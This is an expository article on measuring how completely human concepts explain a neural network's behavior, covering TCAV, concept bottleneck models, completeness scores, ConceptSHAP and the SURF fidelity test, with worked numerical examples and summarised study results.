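# Measuring how much of a model's behavior human concepts fail to explain

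## What does it mean to explain a model in human concepts?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does using properties people recognise, such as "striped", "sky" or "legal risk", instead of the raw numbers the network works with. Researchers first developed the approach mostly on image classifiers and later applied it to language models. These explanations nearly always leave something out, and the several ways of measuring how much is missing can give very different answers for the same network.

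### Layers and activations

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from examples. An image classifier starts with the pixel values of a photograph. Its first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear step such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new numbers on. Each later layer does the same with its own weights. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

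A single activation rarely means much to a human reader, but a layer's activations together carry information that becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio (2016) measured this in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, using small classifiers they named probes. A linear probe multiplies each of a layer's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Training the probe doesn't change the network, so Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe after the first block of layers picked the wrong class for 94% of validation photographs, and a probe after the last block did so for 31%.

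### Tying a concept to a direction

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1. For "striped", a photograph of a zebra should give a number close to 1 and a photograph of a bare wall a number close to 0. The definition is exact but admits functions that no person would recognise. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, asked that different people see the same meaning in a concept's examples, that the examples resemble one another, and that the concept matter to the prediction. For explanation, then, a concept is a function of this kind that a person can also recognise and usually name. The fixed set of concepts available to an explanation is its concept vocabulary. *A Framework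 for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses the term similarly, describing concepts as a vocabulary that replaces data features.

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the network's own classes, but a probe can be trained on any label, so researchers also use probes to link human concepts to a network's activations. They collect, say, thirty pictures of striped things and thirty random pictures, run them all through the network and record the activations at one layer. Then they fit a linear probe that separates the two groups. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called the concept vector for "striped". For a new photograph with activations *a* and a concept vector *v*, the concept value is the weighted sum *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + …, which is large when the activations point strongly in the "striped" direction.

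An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about stripes, but not whether later layers use it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised a test for this called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The test measures whether the zebra score rises or falls when the activations of a zebra photograph shift slightly along the "striped" vector (the directional derivative of the score). The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it rises. Since any random set of pictures also yields a vector, the test repeats the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random examples, and discards a concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. TCAV can reveal real faults. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the scores for the mild grade were fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate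 with a more severe grade, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate. But TCAV tests concepts one at a time and records only whether the score rises, not by how much. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from sufficient for understanding the predictions.

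TCAV is a post-hoc method, used to look for concepts in a network that was trained without regard to them. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The model first predicts the attributes and then computes the species from those predictions alone. In a version for knee x-rays, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the bone spur value and get a new arthritis grade.

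Concepts are also easier to read off a model that is trained to use them. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on an ordinary classifier got 9.3% wrong. Some of the behavior that a post-hoc explanation misses may therefore be due to poor probes, even when the vocabulary includes the right concepts. A bottleneck model avoids that problem, but it can be less accurate if its list of attributes is incomplete.

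### Three leftovers in one bird classifier

When people call part of a network "unexplained", they may mean outputs that the concepts cannot predict, activations that the concepts cannot reconstruct, or learned features that nobody can name. A hypothetical bird classifier shows how much these can differ.

The classifier tells two species apart with a single score, positive for one and negative for the other. Its activations just before the score consist of four features, which are directions that an algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder has found without labels. To keep the arithmetic easy, the four features vary independently across photographs. The table gives each feature's weight in the score and its variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. Each feature contributes its variance times the square of its weight to the score's variance.

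| Feature | Variance in the activations | Weight in the score | Variance passed on to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing patch | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Hooked beak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leafy background | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing anyone can name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 20 |

Suppose the concept vocabulary holds "red wing patch" and "hooked beak". Testing how well these two concepts predict the output requires a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the score from the concept values. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) observe in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that every such test needs a surrogate, and the simplifications that keep the explanation readable also make it somewhat less faithful. In this example, the best surrogate captures 19 of the 20 units of variance in the score, so the output residual is 5%. Completeness scores are meant to measure this kind of gap.

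The same two concepts rebuild the activations poorly, because they cover only 3 of the 10 units of variance. The activation residual is therefore 70%, and nearly all of it is foliage that has no effect on the answer. The share of features that nobody can name is one in four, or 25%.

Changing the vocabulary affects each of these figures differently. Adding "leafy background" lowers the activation residual from 70% to 10% but leaves the output residual at 5%. If the vocabulary is instead "hooked beak" and "leafy background", the activation residual is 30% and the output residual is 95%. The share of unnamed features stays at 25% throughout because it does not depend on the vocabulary. TCAV would not distinguish the wing patch from the beak. Both have positive weights, so both would get the top score of 1.0, although the wing patch accounts for eighteen times as much of the output as the beak.

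The two residuals are mathematically linked, but only in one direction. Kůr and colleagues prove that the typical error in the output is at most a constant times the reconstruction error, which is the typical gap between the original and rebuilt activations. The constant is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference in its activations. For the bird classifier, the constant is √(3² + 1² + 0² + 1²), about 3.3, and the reconstruction error with the original two concepts is √7, about 2.6. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 8.8 points in the score, though the actual error is 1 point.

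Kůr and colleagues also found output errors well below the permitted maximum in ResNet-50, using concepts that algorithms had extracted from its activations. The error was about a quarter of the maximum just before the final layer and about a tenth slightly earlier in the network. This was partly because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that barely affect the class scores, like the foliage in the bird example. Reconstructing the activations well therefore gives some assurance that the output error is small, but a small output error doesn't show that the activations were reconstructed well.

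The count of unnamed features is the least settled of the three because it depends on who names the features and from what list. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that two earlier labelling methods could explain only 52.9% and 65.9% of a network's neurons, the units that produce its activations. Some of the other neurons may respond to things that a bird-watcher or architect could name but that were missing from the label set, while others may match no human concept. Yeh and colleagues remark that even if a set of discovered concepts recovers the predictions very well, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain if the set makes no sense to people.

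### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the original model, mistakes included, while its accuracy is how closely they match the true labels. An explanation of a model needs fidelity, so Ramaswamy and colleagues fit their explanation to the classes the network predicted rather than to the true labels.

Suppose the bird classifier is right on 80 of 100 photographs. If its scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, an output residual of 5% means that the surrogate picks the other species on about 7 of the 100. Either the classifier or the surrogate is right on each of those 7, so the surrogate could be right on anywhere from 73 to 87 photographs. At 87, it would be more accurate than the classifier, but anyone using it to learn how the classifier works would miss 7 of the classifier's mistakes.

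A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model and still predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. He measured each fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The surrogate matched the network's predictions at 0.92 but the actual costs at only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The small part of the network's output that the surrogate missed included what made the network more accurate than the directly trained linear model. In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 both for middle incomes and for the highest tenth of incomes, but the surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network for middle incomes and more accurate for the highest tenth.

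Fidelity is a limited measure because it compares the models' outputs and not how they arrived at them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. Anyone who took that rule for the model's own would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

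### When the missing concept is the one that matters

The seven photographs that the bird surrogate gets wrong mostly show birds whose wing patch and beak leave the score near zero, so the unnamed feature determines whether it is positive or negative. A user who knows only about wings and beaks can therefore explain how the model classifies the easy birds, but will be wrong about some of the hard ones. Rudin argues that if a tenth of a set of explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust the explanations or the model behind them. That standard is too strict for sorting finches, but it is reasonable for parole, where each decision affects a person and no one can tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong.

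A gap in the vocabulary can also hide the main cause of a prediction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a case where several known concepts are mildly related to the output but the critical one remains undiscovered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models that depend on a signal of this kind. In one experiment they pasted a hospital tag onto hand x-rays of prepubescent children, and the network learned to estimate bone age from the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as dependent on a signal only if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

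TCAV revealed the fault when the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts to test, but it struggled with the blur even when they included it. When they left the false signal out, the scores of the remaining concepts did not detectably differ between a faulty network and a sound one. This null result comes from a single statistical test, so a faint trace may exist, but a doctor reviewing the clinical concepts would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

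The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had TCAV results and knew which false signals might be present gave the faulty classifier a median of 2. The median was 3 among those who had TCAV results but no warning, and 4 among those who had no explanation.

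## How is the completeness of a concept set calculated?

The doctor in the bone-age example could not tell from the TCAV scores that the list of concepts lacked the hospital tag. A completeness score is one way to detect such a gap. It compares the network's normal accuracy with its accuracy when one of its layers carries only the concept values. Yeh and colleagues proposed the score in 2019 and published it at NeurIPS in 2020. Several later methods build on it.

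### Replacing activations with concept values

The first step is to cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part turns an input into activations, and the upper part turns the activations into a probability for each class. In many image classifiers, the activations form a grid, with one group of numbers for each patch of the photograph. Yeh and colleagues give the example of VGG-16, an image classifier with a layer that has 49 groups of 512 numbers. Each group depends on a 164-by-164-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

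Each concept is a vector of length one in the space of those 512 numbers. The method also scales a patch's activations to length one, then computes the weighted sum that gives the concept value. This value lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the activations point in nearly the same direction as the concept vector. Yeh and colleagues take a low value to mean only that the concept is absent, so they set values below a threshold β to zero. They then rescale each patch's values so that their squares add up to one.

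Suppose a patch has the values 0.6 for "striped", 0.45 for "grassy" and 0.1 for "sky", and β is 0.2. The sky value is below β, so it becomes zero. Dividing the other two by √(0.6² + 0.45²), which is 0.75, gives 0.8 and 0.6. A patch with half the original values, 0.3, 0.225 and 0.05, gets the same three results, so rescaling discards information about how strongly the concepts are present. Yeh and colleagues rescale for numerical stability. In their 2022 chapter, they define the score without the threshold or the rescaling.

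The upper part of VGG-16 takes 25,088 numbers as input, but ten concepts measured on 49 patches supply only 490. A small extra network, called *g*, therefore maps the concept values back into activation space. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units and trained it so that the upper part, with its weights unchanged, would give the correct label as often as possible. Training only *g* takes less computation than training a whole new classifier, and it keeps part of the original network in the calculation.

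The definition calls for the best possible *g*, but researchers can only use the one that training finds. If *g* is poorly trained, the concept set looks less complete than it is. Kumar and Ahuja also object that the explanation leaves its human reader to do work that a very flexible *g* can do.

### From accuracy to a score

The completeness score is a ratio of two accuracies, each reduced by the accuracy of random guessing:

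completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the model − chance)

A classifier with ten classes might label 90% of test photographs correctly, but only 74% when its upper part can use only the concept values. Random guessing would get 10% right. The completeness score is then (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. A score of 0 means the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they allow the same accuracy as the full activations.

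The correction for chance can change the result considerably. If the task had two classes instead of ten, the same accuracies of 90% and 74% would give 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.60. The network loses 16 percentage points in both cases, but in the two-class task that loss is a larger share of its original margin above chance.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues noted that the score also depends on the design of *g*, the number of concepts, the threshold β and the layer. Yeh and colleagues had chosen the layer by starting near the output and working backwards until the user was happy with it, which the reviewer called extremely subjective. Their reply satisfied the reviewer, but the score still depends on these choices. A score of 0.80 applies to a vocabulary at one layer with one kind of *g*, and two published scores are comparable only if these choices match.

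### How one missing concept can reduce the score to zero

Completeness does not have to grow steadily as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues show this with a model whose input is a list of yes-or-no features, each independently true half the time. Each feature is also a concept. The model answers "yes" when an odd number of features are true, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR).

With ten features, someone who knows all ten can predict every answer, so the score is 1. Someone who knows only nine can tell whether the count so far is odd or even, but the tenth feature is equally likely to keep or reverse that result. Their best possible accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, so the score is 0.

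A vocabulary with nine of the ten right concepts can therefore score 0. A researcher who started with five of the ten features and added the others one at a time would see no improvement until the last, which complicates Yeh and colleagues' advice in the 2022 chapter to label more concepts if the score is too low. TCAV could miss these concepts too, because it measures only the effect of a small shift in one direction, and here each feature pushes the answer up or down depending on the others.

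Another reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper considered the example more pathological than typical, because a subset of concepts usually provides partial information. That fairly describes most image classification, where recognising stripes helps even without recognising hooves. The example mainly shows that the score is not the fraction of relevant concepts found.

### Correct labels and agreement with the model

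The accuracies in the formula measure how often each prediction matches the true label. Neither measures how often the concept-based prediction matches the model's own. Suppose that the model is right on 90 of 100 photographs and the concept-based version is also right on 90. The score is 1, but the two may still give different answers:

| Photographs that the concept-based version gets wrong | Photographs on which the two agree | Completeness score |
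|---|---|---|
| The model's 10 errors, with the same wrong answers | 100 | 1 |
| The model's 10 errors, with different wrong answers | 90 | 1 |
| 10 photographs that the model gets right | 80 | 1 |

Two predictors that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on up to 20% of inputs. In the earlier example with a score of 0.80, the predictors are 90% and 74% accurate, so they could disagree on anywhere from 16% to 36% of inputs.

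The score can also vary while agreement stays fixed. With chance accuracy at 50%, the surrogate that disagreed with the bird classifier on 7 of 100 photographs could score anywhere from 0.77 to 1.23, depending on which of the two was right on each of those 7.

Replacing the true labels with the model's own predictions solves this problem. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) does this, and gives the example of a model that decides on loans. Whether an applicant later repays the loan is irrelevant to how their profession affects the model's decision. With the labels replaced, the model's "accuracy" is 100% by definition, so the score depends only on agreement with the model's predictions. Kumar and Ahuja point to an existing measure of this kind in ICE, a concept-discovery method, which counts how often the original and reconstructed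 networks choose the same class.

The Python library PyTorch Concepts still uses the label-based version. Its function *torch_concepts.nn.functional.completeness_score* takes the true labels and the predictions of both the original and the concept-based model. By default, it compares each model's predictions with the labels using ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

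Some researchers have also compared completeness scores with accuracy in a way that the original formula does not support. *GCExplainer* (2021) discovers concepts in neural networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. It reports a completeness score of 0.964 for a network with an accuracy of 0.956, and cites the closeness of the two numbers as evidence that the concepts represent the network's reasoning well. But the formula of Yeh and colleagues divides by the network's accuracy above chance, so concepts that fully recover the network's accuracy score 1, whatever that accuracy is. Even if both numbers were plain accuracies, the predictions made from the concepts could differ from the network's own on up to 8% of cases.

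### An exact formula for one yes-or-no concept

For a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible answers, Feng and colleagues show that there is no need to train *g*. They write the model's answer *h* and the concept *c* as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The highest possible agreement with the model is then

½ + ½ × [P(*c* = +1) × |E(*h* given *c* = +1)| + P(*c* = −1) × |E(*h* given *c* = −1)|]

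Here P is the share of inputs with that concept value, and E is the model's average answer on those inputs. The formula works because *g* receives only two inputs, "concept present" and "concept absent", so the best *g* gives the model's more common answer in each case.

Suppose 30% of photographs contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of them and for 5% of the rest. Its average answer is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when stripes are present and 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 when they are absent. The part in brackets is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87, so the concept "striped" predicts the model's answer on 93.5% of photographs. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the completeness score is (0.935 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.87. The part in brackets always equals the completeness score in this two-answer setting.

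When one answer is more common than the other, even an irrelevant concept can score above zero. In the example, the model answers "zebra" for 30.5% of all photographs. For an irrelevant concept, such as whether someone took the photograph on a Tuesday, that share would be the same in photographs with and without the concept. Always predicting "not a zebra" would then match the model 69.5% of the time, for a completeness score of 0.39. The best constant answer would be a more useful baseline than random guessing.

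A concept can also be informative without raising the score. If the model answered "zebra" for 40% of striped photographs and 5% of the others, stripes would make that answer eight times as likely. But "not a zebra" would still be the more common answer in both groups, so knowing whether a photograph has stripes would never change the best guess of the model's answer. Concepts that help explain rare answers may therefore add very little to the score.

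Feng and colleagues use the formula to compare completeness with TCAV. They associate completeness with sufficiency (whether the concept is enough to predict the answer) and TCAV with necessity (whether the concept is present whenever the model gives that answer). In one of their experiments, the concept "cat family" is necessary for the answer "Persian cat" but not sufficient, since the animal could be a cheetah. The concept "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary for a model that only has to recognise the cat family.

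### Dividing the credit among concepts

A completeness score describes a whole concept set. Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP to estimate how much each concept contributes to that score. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, by treating the concepts as the players and the completeness score as the payoff.

Suppose that "striped" alone has a score of 0.60, "grassy" alone has 0.50, and the two together have 0.80. With no concepts, the score is 0. Their separate scores add up to more than 0.80 because they carry some of the same information. ConceptSHAP considers every order in which the concepts could join the vocabulary:

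| | Gain if added first | Gain if added second | ConceptSHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Grassy | 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Total | | | 0.80 |

The general formula for a concept *i* in a set of *m* concepts averages the same kind of gain over every subset *S* of the others:

value of *i* = sum over *S* of [(*m* − |*S*| − 1)! × |*S*|! ÷ *m*!] × [score of *S* with *i* − score of *S*]

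The factorials count the orders in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*. In the XOR example, a concept makes a difference only when it comes last, which happens in 1/*m* of the orders. With ten concepts, each therefore receives 0.1.

Yeh and colleagues chose this rule because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The values add up to the full score, interchangeable concepts receive equal values, and a concept that never changes the score receives zero. If one completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of their values. The last condition lets researchers calculate values for each class, so "grassy" can have one value for rabbits and another for whales.

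An exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each new concept, reaching about nine quadrillion for 53 concepts. Yeh and colleagues instead estimated the values with a regression method.

A concept's ConceptSHAP value also depends on the other concepts in the set. If "striped" were the only concept and scored 0.80, adding an exact duplicate would give each copy 0.40, even though the network's use of stripes had not changed. A low value may therefore mean that the concept matters little or that another concept overlaps with it.

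ConceptSHAP divides up the classifier's accuracy over many inputs. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead divides up the model's score for a class on a single input, and uses "completeness" to mean that the contributions add up exactly to that score, apart from a constant. They always do, because whatever the discovered concepts leave out counts as one more contribution. If the class score is 7, the wing patch might contribute 4, the beak 1 and the remainder 2. The sum would be just as exact if the remainder contributed all 7, so the size of the remainder, not completeness in this sense, shows how much the concepts explain.

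### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested their score together with an algorithm that finds concepts without human labels. The algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and *g* together to maximise the probability of the correct labels. It also favours vectors that are close to the activations of actual patches and differ from one another, so that a person has a chance of seeing what a concept's best-matching patches share. Because the algorithm searches for complete sets, a high score in these experiments shows that a small set of directions can support the network's accuracy, but not that a vocabulary chosen by people would do so.

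The first test used artificial images for which the correct concepts were known. Each image could contain up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, but only five kinds affected the 15 yes-or-no labels. Some labels depended on a single shape, and others on combinations, including XOR. Twenty graduate students looked at ten matching images for each discovered concept and chose the shape the images had in common. Each student judged two of the five discovery methods, so each method had eight judges.

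With the completeness-based method, every judge identified all five relevant shapes. Judges identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and 3.75 with a standard clustering method. With ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, the average was 3.0 or slightly lower, depending on how the images were divided. The other methods sometimes found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept or picked out irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that optimising for completeness can recover the right concepts when they are simple and few. But eight judges per method is a small sample, and the study did not cover real photographs.

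For real photographs, the team used Animals with Attributes, which covers 50 kinds of animal, and a classifier that was right on 90% of the test images. The algorithm produced 70 concepts, and 53 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. The completeness score stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. Because chance accuracy is 2%, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% using the concepts alone. The score was much lower when the team removed the completeness objective from the algorithm.

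Some of the 53 concepts were easy to describe. One matched patches of grass and was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another matched the oval heads with large black eyes that rabbits, squirrels and weasels share. A third matched grey backgrounds that looked like asphalt. The researchers supplied these descriptions themselves, and they displayed only concepts whose matching patches passed a quality threshold. The completeness score covers the whole set, including any concepts that nobody could describe.

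The third test used film reviews from IMDB and a network that classified 90% of them correctly as positive or negative. Each part of the input was ten consecutive words, and four concepts were enough for a score of 0.97. Since chance is 50%, this means that predictions made from the concepts were nearly 89% accurate. The score compares the network's predictions and the concept-based predictions with the labels, not with each other, so the two sets could still have differed on anywhere from about 1% to 21% of the reviews.

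The team then added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review and measured the change in the network's average output, which was originally 0.516 on a scale from negative to positive:

| Concept | Frequent words in matching phrases | ConceptSHAP value | Average output after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, too, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
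| 3 | movies, like, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper asked for a control with random words, in case any odd ending would affect the network. The published table has no such control, but oddity alone would not readily explain why two concepts lowered the output and two raised it. The test therefore supports the idea that the network responds to these concepts. Their success at predicting the answer is less surprising, since "awful" and "excellent" nearly state it.

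Concept 1 had by far the strongest effect on the output, but concept 2 had the higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 does not cover well. The rankings can differ because the first measurement captures how far a phrase can move the output, while ConceptSHAP captures how much a concept adds to accuracy across the test set. The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.90 instead of the required 0.97, perhaps because the team estimated them by regression.

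Another study, *CEBaB* (2022), suggests that high completeness does not make the individual values reliable measures of cause and effect. Its dataset contains restaurant reviews that people labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. With these four human-chosen concepts, the completeness score was above 0.9 for every language model tested, including BERT and GPT-2. The dataset also contains reviews in which a writer changed one aspect, such as turning good food into bad food, so researchers could observe how the edit changed a model's output.

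An adapted form of ConceptSHAP did no better than random estimates at predicting the direction of these changes. Its error was between 1.00 and 1.21, compared with about 1.0 for random estimates. The adaptation used class probabilities instead of accuracy, so the result does not directly test the original method. But it does show that a method can fail to identify what each concept does even when the concept vocabulary is nearly complete.

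### Limits on the output error

Accuracy also ignores changes that leave the top class in place. If the probability of the winning class falls from 99% to 51%, the completeness score stays the same. Kůr and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 framework by comparing the model's full outputs before and after the concepts replace the activations. An encoder turns activations into concept values, and a decoder turns those values back into activations. The framework sets the reconstruction error beside two errors in the outputs, and calculates each as the square root of an average squared difference over the inputs:

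- Fidelity error is the difference between the model's outputs and the outputs that its upper part computes from the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error is the smallest output difference that any function of the concept values could achieve.

The limit that Kůr and colleagues place on the output error, which the bird classifier illustrated, is the right-hand half of a longer chain:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

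Completeness error cannot exceed fidelity error, assuming little more than that both are finite and measured on the same set of inputs. Fidelity error measures one way to calculate outputs from the concept values, which is to decode them and run the upper part of the network. Completeness error measures the best way, which may be better if the decoder is poor. For example, a decoder that always returned half the correct value for the wing patch would cause a large fidelity error, but it would not affect the completeness error because another function could double the value.

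The inequality between fidelity error and reconstruction error needs a stronger assumption, called Lipschitz continuity, which means that the rest of the network can magnify a difference in the activations by at most a finite factor, *L*. For a final linear layer, *L* can be calculated directly from the weights. For several layers, researchers can multiply the limits for the separate layers, but the product may be far higher than the true maximum. For example, if each of five layers can at most double a difference, the product is 32, even if no difference would actually double at every layer.

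When *L* is large, a good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the network's output is preserved. Yeh and colleagues had already warned that a small error in the middle of a deep network may grow into a large one at the output, because deep networks can react strongly to tiny changes.

Kůr and colleagues found a second reason why the limit is loose in ResNet-50, besides errors in directions that barely affect the outputs. Slightly before the final layer, the network has separate activations for 49 places in the image, which it then averages. Averaging partly cancelled the errors at different places, leaving only about 38% of the largest possible error. The limit was almost equally loose across five methods of extracting concepts and sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts, but the tests covered only the end of the network, where *L* is easy to calculate.

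Completeness error is harder to measure because nobody can try every possible function. Training replacements for the decoder and the final layer lowered the error by at most about 9%. The original decoders were therefore nearly as good as the best alternatives found, though a better function may exist.

The guarantee does not work in reverse, because a concept set can reproduce the output exactly and still reconstruct the activations poorly. Suppose the bird classifier's vocabulary contains a single concept vector, proportional to the weights in its score (3, 1, 0 and 1). The concept's value determines the score exactly, so the completeness error and the fidelity error are both zero. Yet the best linear reconstruction of the activations from that value misses 81% of their variance. The concept mixes wing patch, hooked beak and something that nobody can name, so a person who knew its value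 could predict every answer without learning what the classifier had recognised in the photograph.

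## When does a high completeness score mislead?

Concepts with clear names can also score well while explaining little, as the bird classifier's single mixed concept did. The surrogate may rely on computations that no reader could follow. A large vocabulary may capture most of the information in the activations regardless of what its concepts are named. A concept may also only correlate with what the network uses.

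### What the surrogate adds

Suppose a classifier tells zebras from tigers and the only concept is "striped". Zebra photographs have values of 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.8 to 0.9, and tiger photographs fall in between. A surrogate with a hidden layer can learn these bands and answer correctly every time, which gives a completeness score of 1. But a person who sees a "striped" value of 0.7 has no reason to think of a tiger. A surrogate that only adds up weighted concept values could not use the bands, because with one concept it has a single cut-off.

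Kumar and Ahuja object to surrogates that do this work for the reader. In a 2026 paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, they reviewed methods that discover concept vectors without labels and give each vector an importance value. Each method had its own fidelity test, and nobody had compared the tests.

Two of the tests, those for ConceptSHAP and ICE, use a surrogate. ConceptSHAP's test is the completeness score, which relies on an extra network *g* that had about a million learned parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment. ICE's test learns nothing new, but it rebuilds the activations and runs the network's final layer on them. Neither test uses the importance values shown to the reader, so those values could be completely wrong without affecting the result. Both tests also ignore errors on every class except the top or correct one.

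The remaining tests delete concepts in order of importance and record how quickly the network's performance falls. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, MCD fills them in to match their surroundings, and CRAFT, which splits activations into non-negative parts, sets the concept's value to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. A value of zero may not mean the concept is absent, and setting one concept to zero may change others. The altered image or activations may also be unlike anything that occurred in training, which makes the network's behavior unpredictable. If a bird's score drops after someone greys out its wing, the cause could be the missing wing or the unfamiliar grey patch.

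An earlier paper, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025), reports that the deletion score changes with the deletion strategy, though unfamiliar activations matter less just before the final layer, where the output is a weighted sum. Deletion still has one advantage over any surrogate, because it measures how the network responds to a change.

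### A surrogate with nothing to learn

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies each concept value by its stated importance for a class and adds up the results:

score of class *i* = sum over concepts *k* of (importance of *k* for *i*) × (value of *k*)

A final linear layer does the same with its own weights, so a perfect explanation is possible. SURF then compares the surrogate with the model on all classes, using two measures. One is the average absolute difference in class scores. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability error is (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.4, even though both pick the same class.

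To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, which contains photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. The perfect explanation was the final layer's own weights. They made worse explanations by randomising first the importance values, then the concept vectors as well.

| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
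|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, agreement with the model | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's, agreement with the model | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF's, agreement with the model | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF's, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The concept values in the perfect explanation are essentially the network's own class scores, so the best possible *g* should recover nearly every answer. The 9% score therefore probably reflects poor training. The 97.6% score is more worrying, because a trained surrogate extracted almost every answer from meaningless directions. The scores also depend heavily on the training objective, since the same surrogate reached only about 6% in all three cases when trained with a different one.

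Kumar and Ahuja next applied SURF to seven methods, allowing each five concepts per class. CDISCO finds its concepts by matrix factorisation, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that first divides the image into objects. Rank correlation is 1 when the surrogate ranks all the classes in the same order as the model does.

| Method | Agreement with the model | Probability error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
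| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

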